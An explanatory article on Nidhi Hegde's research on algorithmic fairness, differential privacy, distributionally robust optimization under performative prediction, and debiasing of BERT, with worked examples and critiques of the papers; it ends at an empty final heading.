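# Nidhi Hegde's work on algorithmic fairness and its links to privacy

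## What does Nidhi Hegde mean by fairness and by privacy?

Nidhi Hegde is an associate professor of computing science at the University of Alberta. She studies fairness and privacy in machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data rather than follow hand-written rules. She joined the university in February 2020, according to its interview with her, *Innovator Spotlight* (2023), after many years in industrial research at the telecoms company Orange, Technicolor's lab in Paris, Bell Labs in France, and Borealis AI, the Royal Bank of Canada's research institute, where her team worked on privacy-preserving methods. She became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a federally funded research post, in 2021, according to *Nidhi Hegde*, her biography from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). It is unclear whether she still holds the chair. Chairs run for five years, and those in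 post in May 2026 have funding until at least March 2027 (Hemmadi, *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors*, 2026). Hegde is not among the renewals listed that month in *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* (Davidson, 2026). CIFAR's 2026 roster also omits her, but it omits at least one researcher whose chair had just been renewed, and *Nidhi Hegde*, her profile at the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), still gives her the title.

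Banks, courts and hospitals use trained models to help decide who gets a loan, who waits for trial in jail and who needs treatment. Those models learn from records of real people. Researchers in algorithmic fairness ask whether such a model treats some groups worse than others. Researchers in privacy ask what an outsider can learn about the people in the records from the model or anything else computed from the data. Researchers in both fields have had to replace an everyday word with something they can measure or prove, and there is more than one way to do so.

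### Similar outcomes and similar accuracy

In the June 2023 University of Alberta interview, Hegde said that fairness is about the outcomes of a model and "whether these outcomes are similar across different subgroups in the population". More specifically, she said a model should not be more accurate for a majority than for a minority that differs from it in race, ethnicity, gender or age. Researchers call such characteristics sensitive attributes. Group fairness is their term for the general requirement that some statistic of a model's outcomes be about the same in every group.

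The difficulty is choosing which statistic should be similar across groups, and Hegde's definition already contains two, outcomes and accuracy. On the most literal reading, outcomes are similar if the model approves the same share of each group. Accuracy is similar if the model is right equally often in each group. A model can meet one of these conditions without the other, and there are other possible measures. Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022) noted in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* that most of the formal proposals are versions of three core criteria. Suppose a college uses a model to choose among applicants. A is the sensitive attribute, Y is whether the applicant is qualified (1 if so, 0 if not), and Ŷ is the model's decision (1 to accept, 0 to reject). The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical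 bar means "given".

- *Independence*, Ŷ ⊥ A: the college accepts the same share of every group.
- *Separation*, Ŷ ⊥ A | Y: qualified applicants have the same chance of acceptance whatever their group, and so do unqualified ones. In other words, the true positive rate and the false positive rate are equal across groups.
- *Sufficiency*, Y ⊥ A | Ŷ: a decision carries the same information whatever the group. Among accepted applicants, the same share of each group is qualified, and likewise among rejected ones.

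Equal accuracy, a different criterion from these, requires P(Ŷ = Y | A = a) to be the same for every group a. It therefore counts two kinds of mistake together, rejecting someone qualified and accepting someone unqualified, while separation counts each kind on its own.

In a simple example, two groups have 100 applicants each, with 50 qualified in Group 1 and 20 in Group 2. The table compares three ways of deciding whom to accept, with the figure for Group 1 first in each cell.

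| Decision rule | Accepted | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accepted who are qualified | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction | 50 / 20 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 35 from each group, qualified first | 35 / 35 | 70% / 100% | 0% / 19% | 100% / 57% | 85% / 85% |
| Same error rates in each group | 45 / 24 | 80% / 80% | 10% / 10% | 89% / 67% | 85% / 88% |

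A perfect predictor accepts exactly the qualified applicants. It satisfies separation and sufficiency because it makes no mistakes, but it breaks independence because it accepts 50% of Group 1 and 20% of Group 2. Suppose the college instead takes 35 applicants from each group, choosing the qualified first. This satisfies independence but breaks separation, because only 35 of the 50 qualified applicants in Group 1 get in, a true positive rate of 70%, while all 20 in Group 2 do, along with 15 who are not qualified. It also breaks sufficiency, because everyone accepted from Group 1 is qualified, but only 20 of the 35 accepted from Group 2 are.

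The 35-each rule appears to meet Hegde's definition as worded, since both groups have an acceptance rate of 35% and an accuracy of 85%. But all 15 mistakes in Group 1 are qualified people turned away, while all 15 in Group 2 are unqualified people let in. The accuracies match partly by luck, because 35 lies halfway between 50 and 20. With 30 places for each group, they would be 80% and 90%. A definition given in a short interview for a general audience can't reasonably be expected to be as precise as a theorem. Still, equal accuracy leaves open which group bears which kind of error, and that is most of what people argue about in admissions or lending.

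The last row shows the opposite failure, in which the model has the same error rates in both groups, so separation holds, but the accuracies differ. Accuracy equals TPR × p + (1 − FPR) × (1 − p), where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates and p is the share of the group that is qualified. Accuracy therefore usually changes with p, even if the model handles comparable people in exactly the same way. Sufficiency fails for a related reason. Group 2 has 80 unqualified applicants to Group 1's 50, so at the same 10% false positive rate the model accepts 8 of them rather than 5, along with far fewer qualified applicants.

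Whatever the numbers, independence and sufficiency cannot both hold when p differs between groups. If the college accepted the same share of each group, and if accepted applicants were equally likely to be qualified in each group, and rejected applicants were too, the groups would have to contain the same share of qualified people. Independence also conflicts with separation, which requires the same TPR and FPR in each group. The acceptance rate is TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), so it can match across groups with different p only if TPR equals FPR, which means the model accepts qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. Separation and sufficiency are compatible only in special cases such as perfect prediction. In their survey *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) cite several papers that formally prove such conflicts. They respond by matching the criterion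 to the situation, considering, for instance, whether the groups really differ in their rate of qualification and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Peet-Pare and colleagues, by contrast, count the incompatibility as one of four shortcomings of the formal criteria, then largely set it aside, arguing that fairness is a philosophical and political question and that a single universal definition is "likely naïve". They do not attempt their own definition. In their experiments they report accuracy by group, the measure Hegde used to explain fairness to the public a year later. This measure is sensible for some problems. For instance, face recognition software often works less well on Black women than on white men, and comparing accuracy captures much of that complaint. It captures less of the problem with bail decisions, because jailing someone harmless and releasing someone dangerous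 are very different mistakes.

### Where bias enters

All these statistics describe a finished model. In *The ghost in the machine (is unfair)*, an article for the University of Alberta, Chorney-Booth (2022) reports why Hegde thinks a model fails them. She points to how people collect the data, what kind of data they choose and which algorithm they run on it. She thinks any step that leads to an outcome could bias it, and concedes that understanding why this happens in a given case is "a little complicated".

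Hegde's example of a bad choice of data is a police department's arrest records. The people arrested can be a very different group from the people who committed crimes or were convicted. The locations of the arrests and the biases of the arresting officers skew what a model learns about criminal activity.

Separation, sufficiency and accuracy all compare the model's decisions with the recorded outcome, Y. If Y means "arrested", and officers arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, a model could pass all of those tests and still reproduce that disparity. Independence avoids this problem because it does not use Y, but it also ignores every difference between groups, real or spurious. Finding the fault requires knowing how the records were made, because testing the model against the same records will not reveal it.

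Hegde also says that algorithms used in bail decisions have treated certain demographic groups unfairly, because biased data led the algorithms to classify members of those groups as deserving a tough assessment. She describes the algorithm as deciding who gets bail, whereas Makhlouf and colleagues more cautiously describe criminal risk scores as guidance for human judges, which leaves a person responsible for the decision. Hegde also worries that a bank could turn down a mortgage or a business loan because its algorithm treats the applicant's race, gender or location as a sign of likely default, even when the applicant's finances are in order.

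Deleting race and gender from the bank's data would not necessarily help, because other details can stand in for them. Makhlouf and colleagues report that St. George Hospital Medical School built an automated screening system from the records of earlier manual screening. The human screeners had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes, which non-native speakers of English made more often. The system associated race, birthplace and address with a lower chance of acceptance, and this association persisted after non-native applicants' English had improved.

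Hegde gives no example for the algorithm itself in the article, but her 2022 paper does. Standard training minimizes a model's average error, and a small group has little effect on that average. Hegde would like society to place less responsibility for fixing these problems on the people who use these services and more on developers.

### What an observer can infer

Hegde's definition of privacy, also in Chorney-Booth's article, is that observers should be unable to infer personal information about someone beyond what they already know. This does not necessarily mean anonymity, or removing a name from the data. In the article's example, an algorithm might guess a person's health, sexual orientation or politics from the films they watch or the books they buy. A correct guess could reveal something the person would rather keep from an employer or family.

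Past failures of anonymization support Hegde's view of anonymity. In *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, the computer scientist Dwork (2011) lists some well-known ones, including the identification of a Massachusetts governor's medical records in "anonymized" data and of one woman's search history in "anonymized" AOL logs.

In the June 2023 interview, Hegde added a second test, that nobody should be able to infer that a particular person's data was used to train a model. Researchers call such an attempt membership inference. It can matter even if the attacker learns nothing else. For example, if a hospital trains a model only on patients with a particular disease, anyone who learns that a person's data was used can infer that person's diagnosis.

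The first half of her definition goes back to 1977, when the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not enable anyone to learn something about an individual that they could not have learned without it. Dwork's *Differential Privacy* showed in 2006 that a useful database cannot meet this standard. In Dwork's example, a person's exact height is a sensitive secret, and an outsider knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If a database reveals the average height of Lithuanian women, the outsider can work out Gross's height, even if Gross is not in the database.

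The general proof, which Dwork developed with Moni Naor, uses the same trick. Any secret about a person can be scrambled with a key computed from the answers that the database exists to provide. The scrambled message can't be read without the key, but anyone who can query the database can rebuild the key and read the secret. A database is safe from this only if its users learn nothing new from it, which would make it useless.

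Differential privacy is the weaker promise that Dwork and her collaborators put in its place. It compares two worlds, one in which a person's record is in the data and one in which it is not, and limits how far the results can differ between them. Formally, a randomized algorithm K is ε-differentially private if

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

for all data sets D and D′ that differ in at most one person's record, and for every set S of possible outputs. The probabilities come from random choices that the algorithm makes, typically noise that it adds to an answer. The number ε sets the strength of the guarantee. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.11; at ε = 1, by a factor of about 2.72.

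Counting is the simplest case. One person can change a count of smokers by at most one, so adding random noise with a typical size of 1/ε is enough. For ε = 0.1, the published count will be off by about 10 on average, an error that hardly matters in a study of 100,000 people but is too large for a study of 20. Privacy losses also accumulate over repeated analyses of the same person's data. Dwork calls the choice of ε a social question.

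This gives Hegde's second test a precise form. An attacker who knows every other record might start by putting the chance that a given person is in the training data at 50%. After seeing the output of an algorithm with ε = 0.1, the attacker can raise that estimate to at most about 52.5%. With ε = 1 the limit is about 73%, so the protection is much weaker.

Her first test is different, as Dwork's parable of Mary, a smoker, shows. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums go up. She is worse off because of the study, and her insurer has inferred something new about her health. But her premiums would have gone up even without her data, since the researchers could have established the link from other people. Differential privacy limits the harm from Mary's taking part. It does not limit harm from the study's conclusion, and is not meant to, because reaching such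 conclusions is the purpose of a medical study, and this one also prompts Mary to enter a program to quit smoking.

The film-watching example works the same way. A company could train a model under differential privacy on the viewing habits of a million volunteers, then use it to guess the politics of someone who never volunteered anything. By Hegde's 2022 wording, that person would have lost some privacy even though the differential privacy guarantee still held.

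## Can a model stay fair to minorities when its decisions change the data?

Independence, separation and sufficiency all describe a model's behavior on one fixed set of records, but some models change the records. If police send more patrols to places where a model predicts crime, they will detect more crime there, and the next model will learn from those arrests. If a college's model gives SAT scores a lot of weight, applicants will put more effort into the SAT. Peet-Pare and colleagues use both examples in a short 2022 paper for a workshop at ICML, a machine learning conference.

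The paper identifies four shortcomings in the formal fairness criteria and tries to address all but one, the conflicts between criteria. First, the criteria assume that the data don't change. Second, checking them requires knowing each person's sensitive attribute, which developers often lack and sometimes aren't allowed to collect. Third, they ignore people who belong to several groups at once, so a model could pass tests for women and for Black people but still fail Black women. The paper's remedy combines two existing ideas, distributionally robust optimization (DRO) and performative prediction.

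*Beyond Static Classification* (Peet-Paré, 2022), a master's thesis with Hegde as one of three supervisors, gives a longer account of the same work. In the acknowledgements, Peet-Paré thanks the supervisors for their support but adds that they often could not give academic guidance in research areas unfamiliar to them, so the ideas are probably more Peet-Paré's than Hegde's.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

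The standard way to train a model is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which means choosing the model h with the lowest average loss on n examples:

(1/n) × Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the penalty for predicting h(x) when the true answer is y. If 80% of the examples come from one group, that group supplies 80% of the terms in the sum. When the two groups follow different patterns and the model is too simple to fit both, it usually gets the lowest average penalty by fitting the large group well and the small one badly.

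DRO minimizes the worst average loss over a whole set of populations that resemble the observed one:

minimize over θ the maximum of E_Q[ℓ(θ; X)] over all Q in U(P), where U(P) = {Q : D(Q‖P) ≤ ρ}

P is the distribution of the data, θ stands for the model's parameters, and D measures how far another distribution Q is from P. U(P) is the uncertainty set, and the developer chooses its radius ρ. In their experiments, Peet-Pare and colleagues use the χ² divergence, the average over P of (q/p − 1)², where q/p is the factor by which Q changes the weight of an example. Suppose Q doubles the share of a 20% minority to 40%. Its divergence from P is 0.8 × (0.6/0.8 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.4/0.2 − 1)² = 0.25. With a radius of 0.25 or more, the model has to perform tolerably well on a population where the minority's share is twice as large as in the real one.

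The algorithm doesn't need data on who belongs to the minority, so people don't have to disclose it. The maximum puts extra weight on whichever examples have high losses. In practice, the training procedure picks a threshold η, ignores every example with a loss below η, and minimizes the average of the squared excess, (ℓ − η)², over the rest. If the model does badly on Black women, their losses exceed the threshold whether or not anyone defined them as a group.

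But the high-loss examples could be outliers rather than a disadvantaged group, as Peet-Paré concedes. The radius is also hard to choose. In a test with fixed data, Peet-Paré and colleagues tuned the threshold to give two groups about the same accuracy at an 80/20 split. With the same setting and a 60/40 split, the model was right for 66.5% of the majority and 86.9% of the minority. A developer who knew everyone's group could search for a better radius, but Peet-Paré and colleagues admit that this "largely defeats the purpose" of DRO.

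### Retraining on data that the model has moved

Performative prediction is a framework that Juan Perdomo and colleagues proposed in 2020. It replaces the fixed data distribution with a function D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying model θ. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = E_{Z∼D(θ)}[ℓ(Z; θ)]

This is hard to minimize directly, because changing θ changes both the predictions and the data. Many practitioners just retrain: they deploy a model, collect new data, fit a new model to them and repeat. If the process settles down, it does so at a performatively stable model, one that is the best choice for the data its own deployment produces:

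θ_PS = argmin over θ of E_{Z∼D(θ_PS)}[ℓ(Z; θ)]

In a small example from the paper's appendix, a model predicts one number for everybody. The minority, 20% of the population, always has the value 4. The majority starts at 4, then moves to half of each new prediction. ERM with squared error predicts the average, so the first prediction is 4. The majority moves to 2, the average falls to 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4, the majority moves to 1.2, and so on until the prediction settles at about 1.33. DRO settles at 2.66, midway between the minority at 4 and the majority at about 1.33.

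Peet-Pare and colleagues present this as a trade-off, because ERM predicts the overall average better. But there is no trade-off here in performative risk, which is the average squared error on the data that a prediction θ produces. Apart from a little noise, that error is 0.8 × (θ/2)² + 0.2 × (θ − 4)², or about 1.78 for both stable models. A prediction of 2 would give the lowest average error, but neither method reaches it. DRO equalizes the two groups' errors without raising the average error above ERM's, because the majority moves toward the higher prediction.

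### What the theorem guarantees

Perdomo and colleagues had proved that repeated retraining with ERM converges to a stable model under certain conditions. The 2022 paper adapts their proof to DRO, with three assumptions about the worst case:

- *Robust joint smoothness*: the worst-case loss has a gradient everywhere, and the gradient changes at most β times as fast as the model or the data do.
- *Robust strong convexity*: as a function of θ, the worst-case loss curves upward by at least γ everywhere, like a bowl with a single lowest point.
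- *Robust sensitivity*: if the model moves by a distance d, the data distribution moves by at most εd, and the worst-case distribution near it by at most ωεd.

Here ε measures how strongly the data react to the model. It has nothing to do with the ε of differential privacy.

If ωε < γ/β, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ωεβ/γ, which is less than 1. The process then converges to a unique stable model. Take ω = 1.5, ε = 0.1, β = 2 and γ = 1. Then ωε is 0.15, well below γ/β = 0.5, and the factor is 0.3. The paper's bound on the number of rounds needed to get within δ of the stable model is

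t ≥ log(starting distance/δ) / (1 − ωεβ/γ)

With a starting distance of 1 and a target of 0.01, this gives 4.6/0.7 ≈ 6.6, so 7 rounds are enough. The bound is loose because the proof uses an approximation, and four rounds would be enough, since 0.3⁴ is about 0.008. If the data reacted four times as strongly, with ε = 0.4, then ωε would be 0.6 and the guarantee would no longer hold.

The theorem proves convergence but doesn't address fairness between groups, and a stable model can still be unfair. Peet-Pare and colleagues expect DRO to reach a fair stable model because it tends to even out losses, but this is a general argument about DRO, which they support with experiments.

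They also do not show when the three assumptions hold, and call the result "somewhat unsatisfying" for that reason. With ERM, choosing a smooth loss function is enough to satisfy the smoothness assumption. With DRO it isn't, because the maximum of two smooth curves can have a kink where they cross. Peet-Paré worries that taking the maximum could also destroy strong convexity. That worry seems misplaced, because the uncertainty set is fixed within one round of retraining, and the maximum of functions that each curve upward by at least γ does so as well. The smoothness and sensitivity assumptions still need to be justified.

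In another example from the appendix, the majority again moves to half of the latest prediction, but the minority moves to twice the prediction. Under ERM the next prediction is 0.2 × 2θ + 0.8 × θ/2 = 0.8θ, so predictions shrink toward zero. DRO predicts the midpoint between the groups, 1.25θ, so its predictions grow without limit. The experiment confirmed this. The data's reaction is mild enough for the ERM theorem to apply (ε = 0.8, and γ/β = 1 for squared error), but DRO gives more weight to the group that reacts most, and ω has to cover the extra movement this causes.

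### The two experiments

The first experiment tests only convergence. It uses records of 18,358 borrowers from *Give Me Some Credit*, a public data set for predicting financial distress. Peet-Pare and colleagues simulate borrowers who adjust three of their ten features to look safer. The size of the adjustment is proportional to ε, and it doesn't change whether they default. After 30 rounds, both methods had converged at the smallest ε, and DRO had also converged at ε = 1. At ε = 10 both kept moving within a small region, and at ε = 100 neither settled.

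The second experiment tests fairness on synthetic data with an 80/20 split between two groups. Each person has ten features, which average 1 in the majority and 0.8 in the minority. A person counts as qualified if the sum of their features is above their own group's average, so about half of each group is qualified. The minority still has lower features on average, as applicants with fewer opportunities might. People can manipulate five of the features. The model has no data on group membership and has to use one straight boundary for everyone. The table gives accuracy after 30 rounds.

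| Training method | ε | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.01 | 89.3% | 54.0% | 83.4% |
| DRO | 0.01 | 68.7% | 67.0% | 68.4% |
| ERM | 0.5 | 89.8% | 54.0% | 83.8% |
| DRO | 0.5 | 73.8% | 66.0% | 72.5% |

At ε = 0.01, DRO cuts the accuracy gap between the groups from 35.3 percentage points to 1.7. Most of the narrowing comes from lower accuracy for the majority, which loses 20.6 points while the minority gains 13. Since the majority is much larger, overall accuracy falls by 15 points. The overall figures fit a sample of 1,000 majority and 200 minority members, slightly more lopsided than 80/20. With groups of that size, DRO makes about 206 more mistakes about the majority and 26 fewer about the minority.

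That is a large loss, but the minority benefits. When half the people are qualified, 54% accuracy is barely better than a coin toss, and 67% is a real improvement. Whether this benefit justifies the loss depends on the decision and how much harm each mistake does.

Much of the lost accuracy comes from not using group labels. In this data set, a straight boundary can separate qualified from unqualified people almost perfectly within either group, but the two groups need different boundaries. A model given each person's group could use both boundaries and make few mistakes about anyone. Using group membership this way may be unacceptable or impossible, but then the loss is partly due to that restriction, not only to the fairness requirement.

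The two groups also face different kinds of mistakes, even when accuracy is similar. The DRO boundary falls between the two ideal boundaries, so, as Peet-Paré notes, it wrongly accepts more of the majority and wrongly rejects more of the minority, which violates separation. In college admissions, for example, qualified minority applicants would still have a worse chance than qualified majority applicants.

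The experiment is a weak test of the theorem. The paper's main text describes the models in the table as having converged, but according to the appendix, ERM did not converge at any ε, and DRO converged only at ε = 0.01. In the other cases in the table, the parameters kept moving within a small region, though accuracy was fairly steady. Peet-Paré calls the experiments a proof of concept, which seems right.

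### The forerunner: users who leave

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) had already used DRO for long-term fairness. It studied services whose users leave when the service works badly for them. If a speech recognizer often misunderstands a minority accent, some of its speakers will stop using it. The next version then has less of their speech to learn from and serves the remaining speakers even worse. In one simulation, two groups started with equal numbers and similar, high accuracy. Random fluctuations made them unequal, and after 500 rounds of ERM one group had almost disappeared. DRO kept that group's accuracy at about 80%.

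Hashimoto and colleagues prove that if the smallest group makes up at least a share α of the population, a radius of (1/α − 1)² is large enough for the DRO loss to be an upper limit on every group's average loss. Keeping the DRO loss low therefore protects each group, whoever its members are. This limits how badly any group can fare but doesn't make the groups equal, and the limit can be far too loose when a few people in an otherwise well-served group have very high losses. The 2022 paper could have used this result to draw a conclusion about the fairness of its stable model, but does not.

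In the 2018 study, Hashimoto and colleagues also trained text autocomplete systems on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, then paid 1,000 online workers to retype tweets with them. When African-American English was the minority dialect, DRO raised median satisfaction for those tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of workers willing to keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Figures for the majority dialect fell only slightly, so there was little levelling down. However, the researchers simulated the long-term effects from the survey answers.

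Peet-Paré and colleagues set out to generalize this work, which they consider too closely tied to one account of how users arrive and leave. Their framework is broader in some ways, but its data depend only on the latest model, whereas the number of users tomorrow also depends on how many there are today. They acknowledge this limit. A more awkward difference concerns where DRO should be used. Hashimoto and colleagues call it unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, because the high-loss people it protects may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination. Yet the 2022 paper by Peet-Paré and colleagues uses policing, credit and admissions as its motivating examples.

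### A later challenge

Jin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, ask whether common fairness methods still work when the model changes the data. They let the next population depend on both the model and the current population, so their setup can account for users who leave. They show that plain retraining can converge to a stable model that has driven a group out. In the paper's first version, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a majority of 70% and a minority of 30%. The average prediction suits the majority better, so the minority shrinks every round until it is gone.

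One common remedy is to add a penalty for the gap between the groups' losses. Jin and colleagues show that this can turn a bowl-shaped objective into one that curves downward in places, so the usual proof of convergence no longer applies. In their experiments, retraining with this penalty failed to converge.

They also argue that repeated DRO can fail, and that the 2022 theorem avoids this only by making stronger assumptions than ERM needs. In their example, a model estimates the mean of two groups, one at 1 and the other at −1, and each group grows as the estimate gets closer to it. They calculate that the estimate jumps between 0.2 and −0.2 forever, but the calculation doesn't follow their own definition of DRO. In each round, it fixes the worst-case weights for the previous model and then finds the best estimate for those weights. Full DRO minimizes the maximum loss over all allowed weights.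 Here that gives 0 at once, because any other estimate is further from one of the groups, which would then get more weight. At 0 the groups are equal in size, so the estimate stays there. The data in the example also react too strongly to the model (ε = 1) to meet the conditions under which Jin and colleagues guarantee that ordinary retraining converges. So the example shows that a computational shortcut can fail. Their broader conclusion still looks right, because DRO diverges where ERM converges in the 2022 paper's own appendix.

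Their main remedy is to penalize the square of each group's loss instead of the gap between losses:

average loss + ρ × Σ p_s × (loss of group s)²

where p_s is the group's share of the population and ρ is now the strength of the penalty. Squaring makes high losses count for more and, since losses are never negative, keeps the objective bowl-shaped. A second version squares each individual's loss and so needs no group labels. A third uses the groups' losses in the previous round to set their weights in the next, which avoids DRO's search for a worst case. All three converge if the data react mildly enough, and a stronger penalty tolerates less reaction.

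Unlike the 2022 paper, the study also has a theorem about fairness at the stable model. It applies to the group penalty when there are two groups whose members may leave. If the majority always has the lower loss, and larger gaps in loss lead to larger gaps in group size, strengthening the penalty never widens the loss gap. The theory does not extend to neural networks, whose loss functions are not bowl-shaped, but the penalties also reduced unfairness in a small test with one.

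Jin and colleagues also tested their methods on *Give Me Some Credit*, splitting the borrowers by age. Peet-Pare and colleagues had not checked whether DRO was fair on this data set because, they wrote, it contains no demographic information. All three new methods narrowed the gap between the age groups, and the version without group labels seemed to work best.

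## Can stereotypes be trained out of a language model?

The models in the last section could harm people by denying them a loan or a college place. A language model can also do harm through what it writes. If it keeps calling surgeons "he" and nurses "she", it spreads a stereotype, even though it doesn't directly deny anyone a job. Researchers call this representational harm, as distinct from allocative harm, which is the unfair distribution of things like jobs or loans.

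In *FineDeb*, Saravanan, Mullick and colleagues (2023) tried to train such stereotypes out of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Hegde is the last of the paper's four authors. BERT predicts missing words in a sentence but can't hold a conversation, and it was already old in 2023, so the results may not apply to today's chat models.

### Changing the embeddings, then the predictions

BERT represents each word and sentence as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts that BERT treats as related have similar embeddings, which is how a religion can end up close to "violent" or a gender close to "family". The first phase of FineDeb changes these embeddings, using pairs of sentences that differ in one group word. Examples might be "The Christian woman opened a shop" and "The Muslim woman opened a shop". If E is the embedding of a sentence s and e that of a word w, training pushes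 the model toward

E(s₁) − E(s₂) = e(w₁) − e(w₂)

The two sentences may then differ as much as the words "Christian" and "Muslim" differ, but no more. Anything extra that BERT associates with a Muslim woman opening a shop should disappear. A stereotype already contained in the difference between the two words could remain, because that difference is the target.

This approach works for any number of groups. FineDeb uses two classes for gender, five for race and seven for religion. Seven religions make 21 possible pairs, and a method built for a single pair would miss the other 20.

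Changing the embeddings disrupts BERT's predictions because its output layer, which turns embeddings into word probabilities, was fitted to the old ones. In the second phase, Saravanan and colleagues therefore freeze the embeddings and retrain the output layer on news text. Freezing prevents the embeddings from relearning stereotypes from the news text, though the output layer can still learn some.

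### Three tests that disagree

Saravanan and colleagues used three tests. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) had already compared five earlier methods on the same tests.

- *StereoSet* offers three ways to fill a gap. For "Our housekeeper is ___", they are "Mexican" (the stereotype), "American" (the anti-stereotype) and "computer" (nonsense). The stereotype score is the percentage of examples in which the model prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype, so 50 is ideal. The language modeling score is the percentage in which it prefers a meaningful answer to nonsense, so 100 is ideal.
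- *CrowS-Pairs* uses pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "People who live in trailers are alcoholics" and the same claim about mansions. Its score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotype, and again 50 is ideal.
- *SEAT* tests embeddings instead of predictions. For a concept such as "career", it takes the average similarity to male words minus the average similarity to female words. It then compares this figure for two sets of concepts, such as career and family, and divides the difference by the standard deviation. Zero is ideal.

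FineDeb did very well on StereoSet. The table compares its stereotype scores with those of unmodified BERT and two of the stronger competing methods, INLP and Self-Debias. INLP repeatedly removes information from an embedding that a classifier could use to detect an attribute such as gender. Self-Debias prompts the model to produce discriminatory text, then lowers the probability of the words that the prompt makes more likely.

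| Model | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.28 | 57.03 | 59.70 |
| With INLP | 57.25 | 57.29 | 60.31 |
| With Self-Debias | 59.34 | 54.30 | 57.26 |
| With FineDeb | 53.27 | 50.82 | 50.39 |

The other tests gave some contrary results. On SEAT, religious bias rose from 0.49 to 0.67, although all four competing methods that Meade and colleagues could test this way had reduced it. On CrowS-Pairs, racial bias rose from 62.33 to 65.24, and the religion score fell past the neutral 50 to 44.76, which means the model now favored anti-stereotypes. Retraining on news text without FineDeb's debiasing phase also changed some scores, so that phase can't account for every change.

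The results may conflict because SEAT measures embeddings and StereoSet measures predictions, and the second phase changes the two separately. SEAT may also be unreliable. Meade and colleagues doubt it because it detected no significant gender bias in GPT-2, an early text generator that the other tests show to be biased. But neither point explains why racial bias nearly vanished on StereoSet and grew on CrowS-Pairs, since both tests measure predictions.

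Differences in what the tests cover may explain more. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, found a correlation of only 0.325 between StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs gender scores for BERT and similar models, including debiased versions. StereoSet has more items about personality, and CrowS-Pairs has more about behavior. After the researchers fixed faulty items and balanced the types of stereotype, the correlation rose to 0.667. They didn't study race, but the same could easily be true there. If so, FineDeb removed only the racial stereotypes that StereoSet contains, which is much less than removing racial stereotypes in general.

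### The cost in language quality

FineDeb also made BERT worse at language. Its language modeling score on StereoSet fell from 84.17 to between 74 and 78, depending on the attribute. StereoSet has a combined score, ICAT, that weighs this loss against the lower bias:

ICAT = language modeling score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

For gender, FineDeb's ICAT score is 77.70 × 46.73 / 50 = 72.62, up from 66.86 for unmodified BERT. Saravanan and colleagues defend giving up some language quality for less bias, and by this measure they are right. But the weight ICAT gives to each is arbitrary. With the same stereotype score, FineDeb's language modeling score could have dropped to 72 and its ICAT score would still have been higher than BERT's.

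Meade and colleagues found with several debiasing methods that when bias scores improve, language modeling often gets worse, which makes it hard to tell whether the debiasing worked. Damaging a model can make it look fairer, because a model that guesses at random gets a perfect stereotype score of 50.

A rough calculation suggests that most of FineDeb's improvement in stereotype score probably came from something other than damage to BERT's language modeling. Random guessing also gives a language modeling score of 50. If FineDeb had made BERT guess at random on 19% of the gender examples, the language modeling score would have fallen to about 77.7, as it did, but the stereotype score would have fallen only to 58.3, rather than to the 53.27 it reached.

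The combined score, ICAT, can still improve when a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2023) compares ways of reducing gender bias in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's text generator. Fine-tuning raised ICAT from 53.7 to 66.0, the best result for that model, but nearly doubled perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 26.1 to 51.1. The paper's own method, which edits the weights of selected layers, raised perplexity only to 28.9, but it reduced the stereotype score by much less than fine-tuning did, from 71.9 to 69.3.

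Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. FineDeb needs lists of group words, which people have to write, and it may remove associations worth keeping, such as the one between "nun" and "woman". The second worry is well founded. Limisiewicz and colleagues measured how much LLaMA's choice of "he" or "she" depended on stereotypes about a profession and how much it depended on the profession's definition. Their edit reduced the effect of stereotypes from 0.235 to about zero, but also reduced the effect of definitions from 0.320 to 0.038.

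Hegde has since worked on the first limit. In *RobustDebias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) fine-tune BERT and related models with DRO, the worst-case method from the previous section. Their method sorts sentences into groups automatically, then trains on the largest losses in the worst group, so it needs no lists of words to swap and can address several kinds of bias at once. They report much less bias with little loss of performance, whereas DRO had made the 2022 classifier much less accurate.

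It is less clear why this should work. In the 2022 paper, DRO protected a minority of people, whereas the subpopulations in the new paper are sentences grouped by kind of bias, such as those with gendered language or those about religion. Predicting words equally well in each group doesn't by itself make the model treat women and men alike. If the gendered sentences are full of stereotypes, predicting them better could even make the model more biased. The case for the method therefore rests more on its test results than on the theory of DRO.

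### Do the tests predict how chat models behave?

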